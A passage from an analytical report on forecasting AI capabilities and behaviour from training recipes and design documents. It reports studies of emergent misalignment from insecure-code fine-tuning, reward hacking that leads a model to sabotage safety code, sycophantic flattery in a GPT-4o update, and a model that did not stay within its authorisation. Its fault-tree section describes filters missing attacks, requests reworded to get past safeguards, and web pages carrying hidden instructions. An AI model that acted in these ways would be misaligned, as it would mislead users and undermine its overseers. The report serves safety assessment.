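where Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the training compute, and A and α come from a separate fit for each test. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero.

Suppose a model gets 30% on some test, and a model with ten times the compute gets 50%. The values of −ln Q are 1.20 and 0.69, so each tenfold increase multiplies −ln Q by about 0.58. The next tenfold increase should bring it to 0.40, a score of 67%.

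Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, which they scored on twelve well-known tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, but it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

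These predictions were impressively accurate, but the conditions were favourable. All the models used for them had the same general design and the same ratio of text to parameters. The team also left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, since such results are noisy. That is reasonable for fitting a good curve, but it leaves the method with no data when the small models can't yet do the task, as with many of the abilities that worry safety teams. The compute listed in the invented sheet is also about a thousand times that of the largest model in the study.

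According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

Loss predicts task scores much less reliably in less controlled data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before improving suddenly.

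The choice of test text for measuring the loss could reverse a conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when the researchers measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on program code. This complicates any plan to judge general ability by the loss on a single body of text, such as OpenAI's private code.

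Small changes in set-up also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found quite different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean curve while the other's went up and down. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks, in which a task counted as a failure if its scores didn't fit a particular simple curve, so it isn't a general failure rate for forecasts. Krajewski's formula can follow an S-shaped rise that this curve would miss. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may solve some of the problems. Together, the studies support forecasts by a developer that keeps its training method fixed and has checked the trend on the task in question. They give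 much less support to forecasts by an outsider who borrows a curve from another company's models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried a different question, which may suit an outside assessor better. Instead of predicting one model's score, they estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given pretraining budget once they have done their post-training. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and tested over 2,000 more, all with public weights. For each of six tests they drew an S-shaped curve meant to have 98% of the models at or below it:

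q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level, and L is how far it can rise above that level. At 10^24 operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

To test whether the curves would last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve as developers got more out of the same compute. Most periods were only three months long, and the check covered only compute levels that both periods shared, so it provides little evidence about models larger than any before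 them. Accounting for compute improved the predictions only modestly. Across all six tests, the share under the curve missed its target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

### A warning during training

A developer that can't predict before training when an ability will appear may still get some warning during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a string that appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, part of its attention mechanism has to learn to attend to the previous token. Howe measured when this component formed and used that time to predict when the full ability would appear.

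Howe trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The component formed a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run, and models that formed it sooner also tended to gain the ability sooner (a rank correlation of 0.977). Training loss predicted the order just as well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already happening. Howe used half the models to set the width of his forecast windows, about 300 steps, and the ability appeared within the window for all 15 of the others. He then applied the same rule to new models, and it was right for all ten with a wider design and for nine out of ten with a new language.

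Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In another artificial language, the previous token was useful even without induction, so models learned to attend to it whether or not they could ever learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten models that he had prevented from learning induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms.

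These transformers had two layers, and researchers already understood the ability and the component it depends on. Nobody has a comparable list of components for finding security holes or planning an attack. Even if such a list existed, the forecast would need measurements taken during training, so a document written before the run could not contain it. The design sheet could, however, include a plan to take these measurements and to pause training if they trigger an alarm.

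### Abilities that come after pretraining

Post-training, tools, better instructions and more time to work on an answer can each improve an ability without changing the pretraining budget listed in the design document. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain from post-training depends on the subject. Base models came close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge but were far behind in mathematics and following instructions.

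Reasoning in steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it writes out intermediate results, it can use them as input for the next step, which turns a long problem into a series of short ones. Reinforcement learning can then reward the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Neither method requires a lower loss on ordinary text, which is consistent with the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's loss chart.

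Small-scale trials can miss these gains, because some methods only work on large models. Wei and colleagues report that prompting models to reason step by step did not beat ordinary prompting until the models were trained with about 10^23 operations. Training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, though it improved a much larger one. Another group soon got the benefit of instruction training in smaller models of a different type. A developer that tried either method on a small model first might have dropped it.

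Repeated attempts are another way to buy ability after training. If a model solves a programming problem 5% of the time and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution, 50 independent attempts will include at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. In practice attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula for the chance Q that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

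ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k.

The last term lets the value of extra attempts depend on training compute. In their data, extra attempts helped models more if they had been trained with more compute. This is worrying for hacking, because an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked and may lose little when one fails.

Tools change which abilities a model needs. A model with a command line can run a calculation instead of predicting the digits of the result, and it can read an error message and correct its program. The invented sheet gives no figures for the amount of reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning or the number of attempts per task, and an assessor would need all three to say much about the finished system's programming ability.

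METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, sets two triggers for a new round of dangerous-capability tests. One is a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which in common usage also counts improvements in method. The other is the passing of six months, because post-training methods keep improving. The template also has developers fit scaling laws to their results on dangerous tasks. Before each larger training run, it requires an independently reviewed argument that the new model won't cross a danger threshold without the right protections.

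### How expert forecasts fared

If formulas can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear, one might ask experts. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the risk that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

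Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, only months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The test is hard even for experts. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with.

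In a second study, forecasters and experts overestimated how much AI would help novices, which is evidence against moving all expert forecast dates earlier. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use the AI models of summer 2025, some of them with the biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts beforehand how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

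The virologists in the survey were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 16%. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the gap between the two forecasts could partly be noise. Only about nine people completed all the tasks in the trial, so its results can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and they provide little evidence about later models.

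Forecasters thus expected too little of AI on a written test and too much of it in the laboratory. These results are compatible because answering a question about a failed experiment takes knowledge, while a novice in the laboratory also has to know which question to ask and do the work by hand. An assessor who reads "expert level in virology" in a forecast should check whether the forecaster meant answering written questions or helping novices in the laboratory. The estimate of 1.5% is even harder to assess because it concerns a rare event under a hypothetical condition. After hearing about the laboratory result, the participants who answered again lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

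### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public because of a large advance in its hacking abilities. The company said Mythos could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase fix the weaknesses the model had found. The heads of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury summoned bank leaders to discuss the danger.

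In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, described the model Mythos as "right about on trend" for its size and computing power. He added that people had predicted expert-level hacking by AI for years, though he took the danger seriously and argued for some regulation.

Ball and Anthropic could both be right. A model is on trend if its general ability is about what its compute would lead one to expect. Whether it is safe to release depends on particular abilities and on how much damage people could do with them. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must work, and a new model raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 97%. Nobody looking at a chart of single steps would call this a break in the trend. But the chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 54%, which may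 be the difference between a tool that interests researchers and one that criminals can use. (The numbers are invented. Anthropic's decision rested on what it found in the actual model.)

Predicting that AI would learn to hack at an expert level is also different from predicting which model would do so first. Ball made his remark after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and he gives no figures for its size or compute. His remark supports the view that general progress is fairly steady, but it is not evidence that someone with the design document could have identified Mythos in advance as the model to hold back.

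The assessor of the invented sheet is in much the same position. The model has 3.8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, reinforcement learning on coding tasks and a command line, so it will almost certainly be a capable programmer and is likely to have some skill at finding security holes as a result. The assessor can't tell from the sheet whether that skill will be enough to break into a well-defended bank, so the developer should have hacking tests ready before the training run ends.

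## Predicting behaviour from the training recipe

The invented coding model will probably be able to repair a program that fails its tests, and it will certainly be able to delete the tests instead. Several entries in the sheet are relevant to its propensity, meaning which of the two it tends to do: the training data, the reward for code that passes automatic tests, and the rule "ask before deleting anything".

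The developer chooses every part of the training recipe. But "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

### One recipe, many possible models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the training of neural networks is often underspecified, like a set of equations with too few equations to determine a single solution. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data. Something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which of these models the pipeline returns.

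To show this, they trained 50 image classifiers with identical pipelines but different random seeds. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on distorted ones.

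Software meant for hospitals had the same weakness. Ten models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the seed of their last training stage. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but not for those from a fifth type. The team also trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and then trained each copy 20 times for particular tasks. In a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy always lay between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models varied substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

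D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the training data favour the wrong behaviour. One skin-cancer classifier had learned to look for the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in its training pictures, so any model trained on them would tend to learn to use it, and a reader who knew how the hospital had collected the pictures could have foreseen this. In an underspecified pipeline, the data neither favour the fault nor rule it out, so a description of the data doesn't show whether a given training run will produce it.

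A bigger model with more data doesn't necessarily remove this variation between training runs. The researchers took a large classifier already trained on a huge collection of images and repeated only the final stage of training 30 times. The standard deviation across runs was again 0.1 points on the standard test, and 1.9 points on pictures with very low contrast.

The evidence on large language models is thinner. Apart from the seed experiments on small transformers described earlier, it comes mostly from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on relatively few examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds for each model. For some models, general behaviour became significantly worse with only one of the two seeds. But two runs per model are very few, and a result just above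 the threshold of statistical significance may differ little from one just below it.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers were surprised when Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in February 2025 that training a model on code with security holes can affect its general conduct. Their longer study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

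Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers included no comment or warning. As one would expect, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave violent or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they clashed with human values. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

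They ran three control experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned a model on secure code, and the effect did not appear. In the second, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them but showed no similar general malice, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. In the third, they kept the insecure code and changed only the users' messages to ask for security holes, for example for teaching purposes, and the effect again did not appear.

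This last result is the most troubling for anyone forecasting from design documents. The entry "6,000 short programs with security holes" would correctly describe both training sets, but only one of them produced a model that recommends violence. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers seem to express. An assistant looks malicious if it slips a hole into a user's program, but not if the user asked for an insecure example.

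A later experiment used training data that would have looked even less objectionable to an inspector. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned other copies of GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. These copies also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. Copies fine-tuned on sequences that GPT-4o had generated without the instruction gave almost no misaligned answers.

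### How well the finding holds up

According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and the researchers classed answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. They also discarded answers that made little sense.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the most striking rates of misalignment come from questions that were hand-picked or made to resemble the training data. The commenter found the results for Qwen-2.5, a smaller open model, unimpressive, but conceded that even 5% or so might be surprising when the questions have so little to do with code. Another LessWrong post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, reports that a small Qwen model also seemed misaligned under the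 usual scoring method after training on several harmless datasets.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't explain the difference between models trained on secure and on insecure code, since both groups answered the same questions and had the same judge. Other papers have also found this difference. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared matched pairs of this kind for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the GPT-4o experiment, and misalignment rose on all six of its tests, by as much as 23 percentage points on a test of deception.

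The supplement says that its authors know of no one who had predicted this type of behaviour. Owain Evans, one of them, told 80,000 Hours that the team had run a small survey beforehand, without telling respondents that the result was surprising, and that they did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey, possibly the same one, in which experts also failed to predict the result. The respondents had about as much information as a design document would have given them, and they knew much more about language models than most officials who read such documents.

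The same paper offers one explanation, finding that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution of behaving badly on every task is more stable and efficient. Another explanation comes from researchers who found that training on insecure code strengthens certain internal features, including one resembling a "toxic persona", which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code.

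The explanations haven't yet made the effect easy to forecast. Larger models usually show more of it, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found none in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, and instead favours a pattern in which the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorate most. Forecasts based on size and forecasts based on initial alignment could therefore differ for the same model.

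The amount of bad data a model can tolerate also depends on how one tests it. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before the effect appeared. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture. But when its standing instructions concerned coding, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. Testers who questioned the invented model only in ordinary conversation could miss such a fault, even though its users would encounter it every day.

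### When the reward has a flaw

Reward hacking is a more ordinary risk than training on sabotaged code, which few developers would do on purpose. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. The training described in the invented sheet creates an obvious opportunity for this because the reward depends on automatic tests.

Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software treats as success.

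The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to its training tasks. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made its conversations look harmless, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with tools.

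Changing about one line of the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. As with the requests for insecure code, the effect of the same conduct depended on whether the surrounding text made it look permitted. A design sheet that gave only the tasks and the reward would omit this line.

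The experiment shows that this can happen with an ordinary reward. It doesn't show how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and selected vulnerable tasks.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

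OpenAI had several chances to catch this in its review before the release. The model did well on the standard tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it, though a model that flatters its users would be expected to do well in such a trial. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its written specification already prohibited it, and OpenAI released the model because the test and trial results were good.

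### What can be foreseen

The GPT-4o episode also supports the opposite view, that much behaviour is predictable. Researchers already knew that models trained on people's approval learn to pander. Someone who saw a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings in a list of planned changes could have predicted more flattery without any access to the model. Betley and colleagues likewise treat reward hacking as a familiar type of failure and cite work on it from 2016.

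An assessor can make similar forecasts from the invented sheet. If the automatic tests are weak, the model will very probably learn to pass some of them without doing the job, because the reward depends only on passing. Even without further detail, the assessor can use this forecast to ask whether the model can edit the tests, whether there are hidden tests it never sees, and whether anyone reads a sample of the programs that pass.

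A reader can't tell from the sheet which trick the model will learn, how often the model will use it, or whether the behaviour will spread to other work. In OpenAI's case, the size of the problem depended on the balance between the old and new rewards, which no one could have worked out from a list of changes. A list of known failures also has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "The model may behave in undesirable ways" is true of every design, so anyone who approved a system on that basis would have learned nothing from it.

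No one is known to have expected emergent misalignment before 2025. Now any assessor who sees a batch of sabotaged or dishonest examples in a fine-tuning plan has a reason to order broad tests. Assessors can add risks like this to their list of things to check for, but only after each one has surprised someone.

### The written specification

A specification describes a model's behaviour directly, so it seems to be the best evidence of how the model will act. Its first weakness is that its rules can conflict. The invented sheet requires the model to follow the user's instructions and to ask before deleting anything. If a user writes, "Clear out this folder and don't bother me with questions," the model can't follow both rules, and the sheet has no third rule to decide which takes priority.

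*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 generated requests that set one reasonable value against another. The models' answers differed markedly in over 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification and found that frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the requests on which the models disagreed most.

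All five of those models come from a company with one published set of rules, so a reader of the rules alone could not have predicted how their answers would differ. The AI systems that judged compliance also agreed with one another only moderately, so in hard cases it may be unclear whether a model has broken the specification. The researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble, so their rates are a poor guide to everyday use, where most requests don't bring rules into conflict.

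A model may break a rule even when the rule is clear. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authorisation in internal tests. Limits of this kind, such as "ask before deleting anything", are easy to write down, but OpenAI learned how well its model kept to them by testing it after training.

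### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Tests are also limited by their scale. A developer might try a few thousand requests before release, while users may send billions. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would probably not show up in the test, but would then occur thousands of times in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate such failures from a test in which none has happened, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Measuring p shows how close each request came to producing the behaviour, whereas checking one answer shows only whether that answer was bad.

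The method then looks at how p grows among the most dangerous requests. It has four steps.

1. Measure p for every request in the test, either by sampling many answers or, for a fixed piece of text, by reading the probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of all test requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
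4. Extend the line. The score that one request in n will reach is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of about n requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight. In terms of p, they assume that −ln p(n) shrinks as a power of n.

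As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the worst has a p of one in 10,000. Between those two points, a tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives the last three rows of the table.

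| Rank of the request | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| worst in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| worst in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| worst in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| worst in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| worst in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly have turned up no bad answers. But among a million users, someone is likely to send a request that the system answers badly about one time in 15.

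Small probabilities add up even when no single request is especially dangerous. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk and the share of requests whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, based their forecasts on between 100 and 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time.

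Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so a large relative error could still be a small absolute one. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. More importantly for safety, it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

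Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out all the other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method also works for behaviour that no user has asked for. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might use to make the model a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had yet made the misaligned choice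 the more likely one. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does with real tools.

The most serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Real users find new uses for a product, and attackers change their approach when it fails. The experiments also covered increases in scale of at most three orders of magnitude.

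Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast could be badly wrong even without a change of source. They took real messages to chatbots that others had marked as toxic, and tried to forecast how likely the worst message was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

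Their analysis traces the error to three sources. Part of it is chance, because there are only ten scores. Another part arises when the true line bends, so the danger rises faster or more slowly than the test suggests. The most damaging part comes from kinds of request too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. If one attack in 300 uses a special technique, a test with 44 requests will usually contain no example of it, and the line will describe only the ordinary attacks. A better formula can't fix this if the ordinary requests carry little information about the rare ones.

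Schwarzer and Niekum gave models extra training to make their behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, used the model's behaviour on the test set to forecast its behaviour in deployment, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The extra training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training, and made the worst leak far less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14.

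Making a model more predictable can also make it less safe. In an early version of the password experiment, the forecast became more accurate partly because the model got worse, with the highest probability of a leak rising from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers prevented this by blocking any adjustment that improved the forecast through a higher risk score. They also had the 4-billion-parameter models write longer replies, in case the training had only moved the leaks to a later sentence. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model in none.

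Schwarzer and Niekum trained nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and most of their tasks were artificial. Their first attempts on the toxic messages ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler form of training avoided this, cut the squared error to about a third, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The method needs a very large number of scored requests during training, so it suits developers who will later need to make many forecasts from small tests.

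Other researchers look for the rare failures directly. In importance sampling, testers deliberately make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* cites 10- to 20-fold reductions in the number of answers needed with this technique, and claims a larger reduction with a different method. Deliberately causing many failures does little harm if the failure is a rude word, but a model with a command line and web access would need a closed test environment.

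The invented service expects two million sessions a day. If the developer tests 1,000 sessions, forecasting even one day's traffic means extrapolating by a factor of 2,000, twice the largest factor that Jones and colleagues checked. A test of 10,000 sessions would reduce the factor for a day to 200, well within the range they checked, but the factor for a month of 60 million sessions would still be six times their largest. To measure the elicitation probabilities, the developer might have to run each of the 10,000 test sessions 100 times, which is a million runs.

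## Hazard analysis of the whole system on paper

Even an accurate failure rate for the model would not give the risk of the invented service, because the harm from a command also depends on whether something blocks it and where it runs. Even a routine command can do a great deal of harm on a hospital's computer. Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and chemical plants face the same problem, and they work through possible failures on paper while they can still change the design. Their main methods are failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees, probabilistic risk assessment and system-theoretic process analysis.

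### Starting from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of the system's parts and what each should do. For each part, the analysts write down how it could fail, what would happen to the rest of the system, and how anyone would notice. They often score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, which gives a table of failures in order of priority. Three rows for the invented sheet might read:

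| Part | Failure | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | lets through a request for help with an attack | the model may carry out the attack | the answer filter may catch the result |
| Command log | stops recording | nobody can reconstruct what happened | someone sees a gap in the log |
| Web access | delivers a page with hidden instructions | the model may obey the page instead of the user | nothing in the sheet would reveal it |

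The table treats one failure at a time, whereas a fault tree shows which combinations of failures are dangerous. The analysts choose one bad outcome, the top event, and work backwards to everything that could cause it. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. They need a description of how the parts connect and a probability for each basic failure. From the finished tree, they can work out which combinations of failures lead to the top event and how probable the top event is.

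### A fault tree for the invented sheet

Suppose the top event is that a session of the invented service attacks an outsider's computer. This could happen if a user asks for an attack and both the request filter and the answer filter miss it. The model could also start an attack without being asked, perhaps while looking for a shortcut in a coding task.

For attacks that users request, suppose that each filter misses one in 1,000. If the filters fail independently, the chance that both miss the same attack is

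q² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. This multiplication is valid only if a failure of the first filter makes a failure of the second no more likely. Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a "beta factor", β, the share of each barrier's failures that affect both barriers at once:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The two filters together then miss about 100 times as many attacks as they would if they failed independently, but only about a tenth as many as one filter alone. The table assumes that one in 1,000 of the service's two million daily sessions includes a request for an attack, or 2,000 such requests a day.

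| Failures with a common cause | Chance that both filters fail | Average time between double failures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 days |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 250 days |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 46 days |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 5 days |
| all | 1 in 1,000 | half a day |

A third filter of the same kind would reduce the figure to one in a billion if all three were independent. If the same tenth of failures affected all three, the figure would stay at about one in 10,000.

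The design may have no barrier against attacks that the model starts itself. If the filters are applied only to messages between user and model, they don't check the model's commands, and the log records commands without stopping them. If the model started an attack in one session in ten million, the service would carry out one about every five days, as often as in the case with 10% common causes. Better filters would not change this rate. The assessor can see from the tree, without any of these numbers, that the design lacks a check on commands.

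### Why copies of a model fail together

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so a request that gets past one is likely to get past the other, whereas two pumps of the same make usually wear out at different times. If both copies read the same text under the same instructions and always choose their most probable answer, they should fail on exactly the same requests. A developer may well build both filters from copies of one model, or even from the model they are supposed to guard, because it is the most capable one available.

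Using models from different companies should help, but they may have been trained on much the same web pages and so make some of the same mistakes. Attackers make the problem worse by rewording a request until it gets through, so the requests that reach the second filter have already got past a similar one.

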